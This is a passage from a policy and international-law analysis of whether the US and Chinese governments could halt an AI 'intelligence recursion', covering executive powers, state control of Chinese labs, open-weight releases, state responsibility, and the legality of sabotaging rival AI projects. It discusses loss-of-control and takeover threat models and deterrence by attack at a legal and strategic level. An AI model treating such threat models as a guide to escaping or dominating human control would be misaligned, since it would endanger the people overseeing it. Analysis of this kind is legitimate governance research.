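| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Voluntary early access | Voluntary, up to 30 days | No |

A president determined to stop a recursion could threaten several measures at once and settle the matter in private. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observes that simply having a power available can provide enough leverage. The appeals court's deference to the Pentagon would encourage a president to try this, and Anthropic's quick compliance in June suggests that companies may obey a measure before contesting it, even when its legal basis is doubtful.

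Anthropic gave way to the government when it stood to get its models back soon, which is a good reason to think Washington could stop one company for a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the government could keep the whole industry from a recursion for years. In February, Anthropic had refused when the Pentagon asked it to abandon principles it considered essential. A company whose future depended on a recursion might resist just as hard, and would have time to take the government to court.

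Congress could supply the missing power, but the proposals that came out of these disputes address other matters. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen control over foreign customers. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing, reports that a defence bill for next year would stop the government from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. However, a recursion could be well advanced before a company had anything to deploy.

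A law meant to stop a recursion would have to cover training and internal use explicitly. It would also have to bind cloud providers, so that a developer could not move the work to another site.

### Whether officials would want to

The administration has shown that it will take harsh action against an AI company. But it punished Anthropic in February because it wanted freer military use of AI, and it acted in June because it was worried about hackers. As far as the public record shows, it wasn't responding to another country's threat either time.

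A long halt is unattractive to Washington because the country depends on AI. AI investment makes up a noticeable share of the American economy, and the armed forces want more of the technology. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the same meeting where he threatened its maker, Anthropic. After the ban, officials kept discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to settle the June dispute quickly because a prolonged ban might shake confidence in American AI as a whole. If a few weeks without two models made officials uncomfortable, stopping the industry's most valuable research indefinitely would be far harder, especially if they appeared to be following China's orders.

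Political will can change quickly, though. Many Republicans called Biden's reporting rule overreach, and Trump cancelled that rule and an export rule covering model weights. By the summer of 2026, his administration was reviewing models before release and had used export controls on AI more aggressively than Biden did. The discovery that Mythos could find dangerous software flaws seems to have changed officials' minds. Firm evidence of a recursion might do the same. So might an act of sabotage, although it could just as easily make officials want to protect the industry.

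The AI industry lobbies against wider government powers, as in CCIA's complaint about the supply-chain ruling, and spends money on elections. That spending seems to have achieved little in the November 2026 midterms. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis from the news site Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring AI safety did well.

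Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas could force companies to disclose some of what they are building, even without a new law. Congress also has to renew the Defense Production Act regularly, and could add powers over AI each time.

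It is unclear whether Congress would add power over training. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blame on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, and Congress could respond to those worries with strict AI laws that don't address recursion. Transformer found that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so most members have little electoral reason to take on a harder and less familiar problem. Transformer considered strong legislation much more likely than before, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

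### What Beijing could check

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers abroad could confirm this by trying to use the model, but they would not have noticed if Anthropic had stopped training a successor. Withdrawing a released model is therefore the kind of restraint that is easiest for Washington to impose and for outsiders to see, but it would not reassure a rival worried about a recursion.

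Even American officials might not be able to confirm a halt. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models that companies choose to submit, usually close to release, and those tests would not reveal what a company was training next. If Washington ordered the halt in a private letter to one company, Beijing would have to trust Washington about what the order said as well as whether the company had obeyed.

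Foreign governments could misread some of Washington's measures. In June the administration cut foreigners off from the most powerful American models just after asking developers to give the government early access to new ones. Officials made both decisions for security reasons, but a suspicious foreign government could take them as a sign that Washington meant to keep the best AI for itself.

Chinese officials can read American court records, which could make Washington's power to restrain AI companies look weaker or stronger. They would see that Judge Lin suspended the February measures about a month after Trump announced them, and could reasonably doubt that a hurried order to halt training would last any longer. A clear statute that allowed inspections would be more convincing, particularly if a company challenged it in open court and lost.

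## Whether Beijing can restrain Chinese AI companies

Chinese officials have more ways to put pressure on a company than American officials do, and a Chinese company is much less likely to fight its government in court. But as far as the public record shows, Chinese officials have used this power mainly to censor AI and to keep technology and skilled people in China. There is no known case of them ordering a company to halt frontier research, though Americans often assume that Beijing can simply tell its AI companies to stop.

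### The state's hold on private companies

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party branch in any workplace with at least three party members, including private companies. A branch inside an AI laboratory can tell officials about the company's plans and pass on the officials' wishes to the company without a formal order. Outsiders can rarely tell how much influence a particular branch has.

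The state also buys small stakes in companies. In 2021, state-backed investors took 1% of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and gained the right to name one of its three directors, which gives the state a voice in the company's decisions.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work. If Beijing received a warning about a Chinese project, it could probably find out quickly whether the warning was justified. Hendrycks fears that Washington could not do the same with an American company.

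Since August 2023, companies have also had to pass a security assessment and register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the Chinese public. But the rules exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory could run an intelligence recursion without registering anything. American law has a similar gap.

Controlling computing power gives Beijing more direct influence over training. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Officials can deprive a project of computing power by restricting which chips a company may buy, but this takes time because the company keeps the chips it already has.

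The best-known example of Beijing's power over a private company is from November 2020, before the AI boom. Officials halted a share sale by Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators the month before. Ant did not sue, and it spent the next few years reorganising its business to satisfy the regulators.

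The Ant case is good evidence that Beijing will accept a large financial loss to discipline a company. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a share sale needs official approval and happens on a publicly known date, while a company can start training a model without asking anyone.

### The Manus order

The best-documented AI case is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. The company began in China and later moved to Singapore, where its parent company re-incorporated. Meta bought it for $2 billion in December 2025. According to the law firm O'Melveny (2026), Beijing intervened after the sale had closed and Meta had absorbed the business.

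In March 2026, Chinese authorities barred Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April, China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo Meta's acquisition of the company. Quartz (2026) reported that the agency's one-line statement cited unspecified laws and regulations and did not name Meta.

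Moving Manus abroad had not protected it, because its founders were still within reach of the Chinese authorities. Anthropic could ask an American judge to suspend the measures against it, but the founders of Manus had no comparable protection. A researcher who cannot leave the country has a strong reason to obey even an informal request, so the same pressure would probably work if Beijing wanted to stop a training run.

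But Beijing took four months to intervene, and it was responding to a deal that the companies had announced publicly. A recursion could be far advanced in that time, and nobody would announce it.

### Limits on travel and exports

Beijing has since extended its controls to many more people. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of 2026. By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips. The internet regulator was also investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading laboratory, over how they handled user queries involving Anthropic's Claude.

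National rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security. The rules also cover people who break technology export regulations, and some analysts worry about how broad the rules are, according to *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026).

Officials also considered restricting the models themselves. In the early summer of 2026, the commerce ministry met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, even unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, adds that officials discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.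 Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported that some policy analysts thought a rule change might be imminent.

The rules officials proposed in October were much milder. On the 16th, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require licences for AI that helps find software flaws. But companies that publish their AI openly would get almost automatic approval, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps without a licence.

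Until the final rules take effect, a company has to register before it transfers or licenses the listed technologies abroad. It must state who is sending and receiving the technology, what it is for and how much the export is worth. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, completed registration within about a week. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered models it had not yet released, according to the business outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026).

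Registration lets Beijing see which technology is leaving the country, but it doesn't limit what a company may build at home. The ministry also consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, according to an official interview on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). Such consultation is an ordinary part of writing regulations, but it suggests that the government doesn't simply issue commands. Commercial arguments seem to have had considerable influence between the July talks and the October draft.

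### Why Beijing might not want to stop them

China's central government favours rapid adoption of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials who have to meet such targets need companies to keep producing better and cheaper models.

China's AI companies also compete fiercely with one another. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a varied industry in which Alibaba was developing its Qwen models long before DeepSeek became famous. Baidu had kept its models closed but began to release some of its leading ones openly. Beijing, like Washington, would therefore have to stop several companies at once.

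Local governments have invested in some of these companies. In March 2025 alone, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan, or roughly $250 million, into Zhipu, the Beijing company now known as Z.ai. City officials want jobs, tax revenue and a famous local company. If the central government ordered a halt, they would lose some of those benefits, and they might be slow to report a laboratory that carried on. The central government can overrule any city, but it first has to learn that the work is continuing.

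Fear of American AI has not led Beijing to slow its own companies either. According to the Straits Times report, Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China, and their response included tighter protection of Chinese technology. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, a cybersecurity company that sells to the government, argued that China needed its own Mythos. An American threat to sabotage Chinese laboratories could easily produce the same reaction.

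### What Chinese officials and scholars say about limits

In a speech on AI in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for better measures "to guard against loss of control". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads the speech as a sign that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance development against security. He also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who cautions that "control" here means more than keeping an AI system from going rogue. It could include the party's control over information.

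The commerce ministry used similar language about its export draft, saying it would help keep AI under human control. It also offered to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. Neither statement commits China to stopping any particular kind of research.

Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Their rule is close to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, although a laboratory might not break the scientists' rule if its managers approved each step.

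In May 2026, Chinese legal experts discussed rules for openly published AI. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they suggested a simple filing for basic tools and a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive frontier models would be kept inside China or withheld from the public. The proposal has more legal detail than the scientists' statement, but it would only limit who can use a finished model and would leave companies free to train one.

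Several Chinese experts told Webster that because Chinese models trail American ones, the Americans will probably run into any extraordinary danger first, and Beijing will then have time to block its own companies' releases. Waiting is a sensible policy for a country that is well behind, but the warning time is only as long as China's lag. It also means Beijing sees no need to act until something has gone wrong in the United States, whereas a deterrent is supposed to make it act before then.

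### Models that nobody can recall

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can copy and run them. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop these releases, by legal or other means. Beijing has allowed them because they bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and because cheap open models undercut expensive American ones. Open release also helps companies that are short of chips, because users can run the models on hardware the companies don't have to provide.

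The most important recent example is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Moonshot announced the model on 23 October 2026 and released its weights on 4 November on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing AI models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that on 3 December the model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

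Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls Kimi K3.1 Pro a "3T-class" model, which presumably means it has about three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a three-terabyte copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. Webster notes that running the most capable open models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, but thousands of companies and universities can afford that.

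Once people abroad have copied the weights, Beijing cannot recall them. Moonshot could delete its own files and close its offices without affecting anyone else's copy. The draft export controls reflect this by exempting technology that companies have already made public.

Sabotage can't bring the weights back either. An attack on Moonshot's data centres might delay its next model, but K3.1 Pro would keep running wherever customers had installed it, including in the United States. In March 2026, the American coding company Cursor revealed that it had built one of its products partly on an earlier Kimi model, according to an opinion column in the Taipei Times (2026). Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Washington would have to act against many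 American companies to remove Chinese models from use.

This also undermines Barnett and Scher's suggestion that countries might have to delete AI systems that can automate AI research. If a company had published such a system, countries could not delete it.

Publication also limits how long a threat can delay the spread of an AI capability. Suppose an American company trains a model that can do most AI research, and Washington, under threat from Beijing, makes the company withdraw it. If a Chinese laboratory can match the model in three months and publishes the result, the withdrawal delays public access to that capability by only three months. To prolong the delay, Beijing would have to stop the Chinese release within those three months, which is less time than it took to act against Manus.

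The real interval could be longer, because Raschka compared K3.1 Pro with models the public can use, and American companies have stronger ones that they have not released. Using a downloaded model for a recursion, with thousands of copies doing research at great speed, would also still take a large data centre, which a rival could find and attack. Sabotage therefore keeps some value against the biggest projects, but open weights let many more people attempt smaller ones.

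A company can make its model safer before publishing it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored only 33%, so the new one is still far better at hacking. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which may restore what Moonshot took out.

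Companies sometimes keep models closed for their own reasons. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as an online service, probably because it wanted to sell cloud computing, Webster argues. It went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Alibaba's choice affected whether outsiders could copy the model more than any publicly known government order did, and the company could choose differently for its next product.

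### More power, less proof

If Beijing ordered a halt, it would have to convince Washington that the companies had obeyed. The public record of the Manus order is a single sentence, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic produced public court records. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that even the news that DeepSeek had registered its models came from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

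Beijing's control over people also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what a Chinese laboratory is doing. They get some idea from engineers who travel to conferences, talk to foreign colleagues or change employers. Travel restrictions cut off much of that information, and a law against leaks would deter anyone who wanted to report that a company was secretly continuing its work. A Chinese employee who resigned and published an alarming letter, as Jacob Coxon did when he left the American company Anthropic, might lose the right to leave the country.

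Stock exchange disclosures provide a little independent evidence. MiniMax had to be careful about what it told investors in Hong Kong because a false statement could bring penalties. But DeepSeek has no public shareholders to inform, and a company ordered to keep quiet about a halt might not mention it.

Outsiders learn more from published models. American researchers can test Moonshot's K3.1 Pro as soon as they download it, which shows them roughly how capable the company was a few months earlier. If Beijing stopped open releases to keep dangerous models from spreading, outsiders would lose this source of information. They would then struggle to tell whether a lab that had stopped publishing had halted its research or was racing ahead in secret.

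Sarah Kreps argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the main danger before AGI comes from a long period in which states are unsure about each other's abilities and intentions. A silent Chinese halt could prolong that uncertainty. Washington could not safely call off a threat of sabotage on Beijing's word alone, so Chinese companies might stop and still be sabotaged.

In September 2026 Beijing and Washington set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Beijing could use the channel to announce that it had stopped a company. To prove this, it would probably have to let foreigners examine the company's computers and speak freely to its engineers, whom it now hesitates to let travel abroad.

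## When international law makes a state answer for its companies

A Chinese demand that Washington stop an American laboratory would be stronger if the United States were legally responsible for the laboratory's work. It usually isn't, because under international law a private company's actions are not acts of the state, even when the company operates on the state's territory and under its laws.

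The exceptions are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which a United Nations body of legal experts drafted over several decades (International Law Commission, 2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but judges rely on them heavily. The United Nations' *Materials on the responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts* (2023) lists 453 instances in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to them.

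A state breaks international law only if conduct that counts as its own breaches an obligation that binds it. Treating a person's or company's conduct as the state's is called attribution. A rival that proves attribution must still prove that the conduct breached one of the state's obligations.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, courts, armies and city governments. If China's army ran an AI laboratory with its own staff, the laboratory's official work would be an act of China. Beijing could not avoid this by classifying the laboratory differently under Chinese law.

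Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that use public powers the law has given them, such as a private security company that guards prisoners. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with its own police. Arrests by the railway police count as acts of the state, but the company's ticket sales do not. Training an AI model for paying customers is much more like selling tickets than making arrests.

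A government shareholding alone does not make a company's conduct an act of the state, so the 1% stake that state-backed investors took in a ByteDance subsidiary would not make ByteDance's research an act of China. The Chinese law that requires every organisation to support intelligence work would not do so either, because Article 5 applies only where a law specifically grants a body public authority.

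Article 8 covers people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for control in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses. For that, the Court required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses were committed, and the contras' heavy dependence on American help was not enough.

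In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser standard, "overall control", for organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice kept to the stricter "effective control" standard in 2007. Even overall control requires a state to do more than supply money and equipment, so buying from an AI company would not by itself meet that standard.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state later adopts as its own. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In its 1980 judgment the Court did not treat the original seizure as an act of Iran, but it held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the Iranian authorities decided to prolong it. Ordinary praise is far from enough, so a president does not adopt an American company's AI research by boasting about it, but probably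 would by taking over the project and ordering it to continue.

### Failing to stop a company

Iran was at fault even before Khomeini spoke, because it had failed to protect the embassy. A state can break the law through its own inaction, no matter who does the damage. Due diligence is the duty to take reasonable steps to stop activity under a state's jurisdiction from seriously harming other states.

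A state's responsibility can depend on what its government knew, as the Corfu Channel case shows. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The judges did not assume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. If Hendrycks is right that the US government knows little about what American laboratories are doing, it might have a partial defence, though a detailed warning from China would weaken it.

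The closest precedent involving a private company is the case of a Canadian metal smelter. According to *The Trail Smelter Dispute* (2016), the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada ran the plant at Trail, British Columbia, about eleven miles from the American border. The company increased its output in 1925 and 1926 and released more sulphur dioxide. Wind blowing down the valley carried the fumes into Washington State, where they caused damage.

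Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to send the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decisions appear in the UN's collection of arbitral awards (UNRIAA, *Trail smelter case*, 1952). In 1938 the arbitrators awarded the United States $78,000. In 1941 they held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, even though no Canadian official had ordered the pollution. They also told Canada to make sure the company complied with limits on the fumes.

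Trail Smelter suggests that a host state might have to answer for a private AI laboratory, but only for serious harm that the victim can prove with clear and convincing evidence. In that case, the United States could point to damage that had already happened, whereas a rival that fears superintelligence wants to act before any damage occurs. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, which would be too late for such a rival.

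In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. A government could breach such a duty by doing nothing, long before a disaster.

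If such a duty exists, Washington could not excuse itself by saying that Congress has given the president no power to halt training, because a state's domestic law is no defence to a breach of international law. But lawyers still argue about what the precautionary principle requires, and Druzin and his co-authors accept that no legal framework for extinction risk exists today. Their argument also applies much less to a rival's fear that an American government might use AI to dominate China than to the fear that an AI might escape control and kill people everywhere.

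### The rule for private spaceflight

States have agreed on a much stricter rule for space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* reproduces, makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether governments or private bodies carry them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies.

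When SpaceX launches a rocket, the United States bears international responsibility for the flight and has to supervise it. No comparable rule applies when the company trains an AI model, as it now does at Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Druzin and his co-authors call the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not specifically address extinction, so it does not fill the gap. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues more broadly that international law does little to regulate the development of disruptive military technologies, which leaves defence contractors and military planners to make decisions that shape a war long before it starts.

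An AI treaty modelled on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would require the United States to license and supervise frontier developers, including their training of models, which current American law barely covers. A rival state could then complain directly to the United States about any developer. The treaty would still have to define which research was forbidden, as the Outer Space Treaty does for weapons in a separate article, which bans nuclear arms in orbit.

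### Three invented laboratories

Suppose three American laboratories each start an intelligence recursion. Private investors fund the first, and its managers make all the decisions. The second earns half its revenue from the Pentagon but runs the recursion as a commercial project. The third starts its recursion because the government asked it to.

| Test | Commercially funded | Large defence contracts | At the government's request |
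|---|---|---|---|
| Organ (Article 4) | No | No | No, unless the government absorbs the laboratory |
| Public authority (Article 5) | No | Only when it uses public powers that the law gives it | Probably not |
| Instruction, direction or control (Article 8) | No | Only for work that officials direct | Yes, for the work they requested |
| Adoption (Article 11) | If the government makes the project its own | If the government makes the project its own | Hardly needed, since Article 8 applies |
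| Due diligence | Possible, if officials know of a serious danger and could act | More likely, because officials probably know more | Matters mainly if the laboratory exceeds the request |

The commercial laboratory is the easiest case. Its work on recursive self-improvement isn't an act of the United States, so a rival state seeking to hold the United States responsible would have to argue that the US government knew about the danger and failed to control it.

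The defence contractor looks closer to the state, but its reliance on government money resembles the contras' dependence on Washington, which the Court found insufficient for attribution. If military officers directed the laboratory's staff in a cyber operation, that operation would be attributable to the United States, but the laboratory's separate recursion would not. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows how little control a large customer may have. The contracts would matter more for due diligence, since officials who work closely with a laboratory cannot easily claim not to know what it was doing.

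The United States would probably be responsible for the commissioned laboratory's recursion, even though private staff did all the work. A grant for a project the company itself proposed, however, might not count as an instruction. If officials asked only for a model that finds software flaws and the managers then began a recursion, a court would consider whether the recursion was incidental to the assignment or clearly went beyond it. The national project that Harris and Harris propose would make most leading American research much more like this third laboratory's.

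The same tests apply to China, though proof would be harder to find. An instruction that reaches a company through its party branch may leave no record. In the United States, contracts, court files and congressional hearings would give a rival more evidence. China might therefore find it easier than the United States to deny responsibility for its companies, even though it controls them more closely.

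Even the commissioned laboratory's work would not be illegal if it were attributed to the state, because no treaty forbids a recursion. The Court observed in the Nicaragua case that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted a limit. Beijing would therefore have no clear offence to accuse the government of.

### Whether a rival could lawfully sabotage the project

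Some sabotage might not need a legal excuse. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, based on a 2024 book chapter, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully use cyber operations to interfere with Chinese AI development. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage illegal in itself, and they think most such operations would not amount to a use of force. They say they are not advocating such operations.

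An operation below that threshold can still be an illegal intervention if it coerces another state over something that state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen would judge coercion case by case, looking at what the attacker meant to achieve. This is awkward for MAIM, because stating a threat clearly makes it a better deterrent but harder to defend in law. A secret operation that merely slows a project makes no demand, but threatening a host state with more damage unless it changes its policy looks much more like coercion.

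The law on cyber operations may also become stricter. An article in Lawfare points out that governments now treat training data and model weights as national security assets, so they have reason to want legal protection they used to resist. It cites nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries to build AI free of foreign control.

The UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as force itself, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a state may not threaten force it could not lawfully use. A threat to bomb a data centre therefore needs a justification even if the state never carries it out. The only possible justifications are the host state's consent, which is hard to imagine, Security Council authorisation, which the United States or China could veto, and self-defence.

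**Countermeasures.** A state may sometimes break an obligation to another state in order to make that state stop breaking the law. The International Law Commission attaches strict conditions to this:

- The target state must already have committed a wrongful act against the state that responds.
- The response cannot involve force. It must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
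- The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate beforehand.
- It has to stop once the other state complies.

Countermeasures require a prior wrongful act, so fear of what an AI project might become is not enough. Corn and Jensen conclude that Chinese AI research would rarely amount to an illegal intervention against the United States that could justify countermeasures. A state that sabotages a project because it wrongly believes countermeasures are justified may itself be legally responsible for the sabotage.

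Even if the host state had breached its obligations, international law would limit how other states could respond. Countermeasures against one state do not excuse a wrong against another, so an operation against the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates would need a justification that applied to the Emirates, even if the United States had broken the law. The Corfu Channel case also weighs against self-help. After the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, saying it needed the evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the deaths.

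The plea of **necessity** suits a dangerous private laboratory better because it requires no earlier wrongdoing by the host state. A state can excuse a breach if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the world as a whole, and the state making the plea must not have contributed substantially to the emergency.

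In 1967 the British government bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker outside British waters, to burn off the oil that threatened the Cornish coast. It had tried other methods first, and no country protested the bombing. But the ship was already leaking, and its owners had little left to lose.

Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning work on a dam project it shared with Czechoslovakia, citing a more distant danger to the environment. In 1997, the International Court of Justice accepted that a remote peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it rejected Hungary's plea. Hungary had other ways to deal with the risks and had helped bring the situation about.

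A rival would have trouble on each of these points. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, so it would be hard to show that the peril is certain. Talks might still work, so sabotage may not be the only option. A data centre that supports much of the host state's economy may count as one of that state's essential interests. And if the United States or China pleaded necessity while racing to build the same technology, the other could reply that the state making the plea had helped to create the danger. A country with no frontier AI would have a stronger case, but would probably be less able to carry out sabotage.

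**Self-defence.** The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this right to an attack that is about to happen. The traditional standard for acting before an attack comes from the *Caroline*, an American-owned ship that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

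Training a model falls far short of an armed attack. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from later getting a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A data centre is harder to connect with a particular weapon than a reactor is.

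Governments stretch the idea of imminence. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) examines Secretary of State Marco Rubio's defence of the American attack. Rubio said the threat was imminent because Israel was about to strike Iran, and Iran would probably respond by hitting American bases. He could still name an expected attack, its likely targets and the event that would trigger it, which a state worried about an AI project could not do with any confidence.

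Some governments, including the American one, say that a state may use force against a private group in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. The United States relied on this doctrine when it attacked Islamic State in Syria. Other governments and many lawyers reject it because the country whose territory is attacked may have done nothing wrong.

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine applies only where a private group has carried out an armed attack or is about to, and a laboratory does not attack anyone by training a model. If that condition were met, Washington's lack of a clear power to halt training might look like inability, so a weakness in American law could become an argument for attacking American territory. Terranova (2023), who examines the doctrine in relation to AI and non-state groups, suggests removing the word "unable". An attacker would then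 have to show that the host government had refused to act, and the armed attack requirement would still apply.

### Could the rules change?

Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" therefore has little support in current law. The UN Charter refers to force, aggression and armed attack rather than acts of war, and research is none of these. But a destructive strike on a data centre could well be an armed attack, which would entitle the host state to defend itself. Once a war has begun, different rules apply, and data centres with military uses can in some circumstances be lawful targets, as ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) notes.

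An illegal threat can still be effective. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not advocating attacks on other countries' AI. States constantly spy on one another, whether or not it is legal. But a state that openly breaks the law gives other countries a reason to side with its victim, which makes the more violent threats less credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that norms will shift, since customary international law changes when enough states act in a new way and accept that conduct as lawful. This change can take a long time, and the states most likely to be attacked would object. A treaty would be quicker and clearer.

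*Article XII* is a draft treaty article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt to superintelligence. It would let a party to the treaty sabotage or even bomb a forbidden AI project as a last resort. Outside emergencies, the party would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the danger had passed. An international council would review each attack. The draft covers projects run by a "State or other actor", so a rival would not have to prove that a company was working for its government.

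A similar draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes the right to attack explicit. According to its notes, it does so because deterrence is central to the agreement and written rules would make the right harder to abuse.

The parties to *Article XII* would agree not to treat a properly limited attack as aggression. A state's valid consent can make an otherwise illegal act lawful, so the United States and China could largely legalise sabotage of each other's forbidden projects. They would first have to agree which research to forbid, and each would still have to stop its own companies or accept that the other might. The draft also allows attacks on countries that never joined, but the parties cannot consent on their behalf.

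## Whether rivals treat companies as arms of the state

Governments have attacked, threatened and blacklisted foreign companies without waiting for proof that the companies were acting for their home governments. These governments' reasons matter for MAIM, because a state that attacks a company for helping an army may care little about the company's research.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

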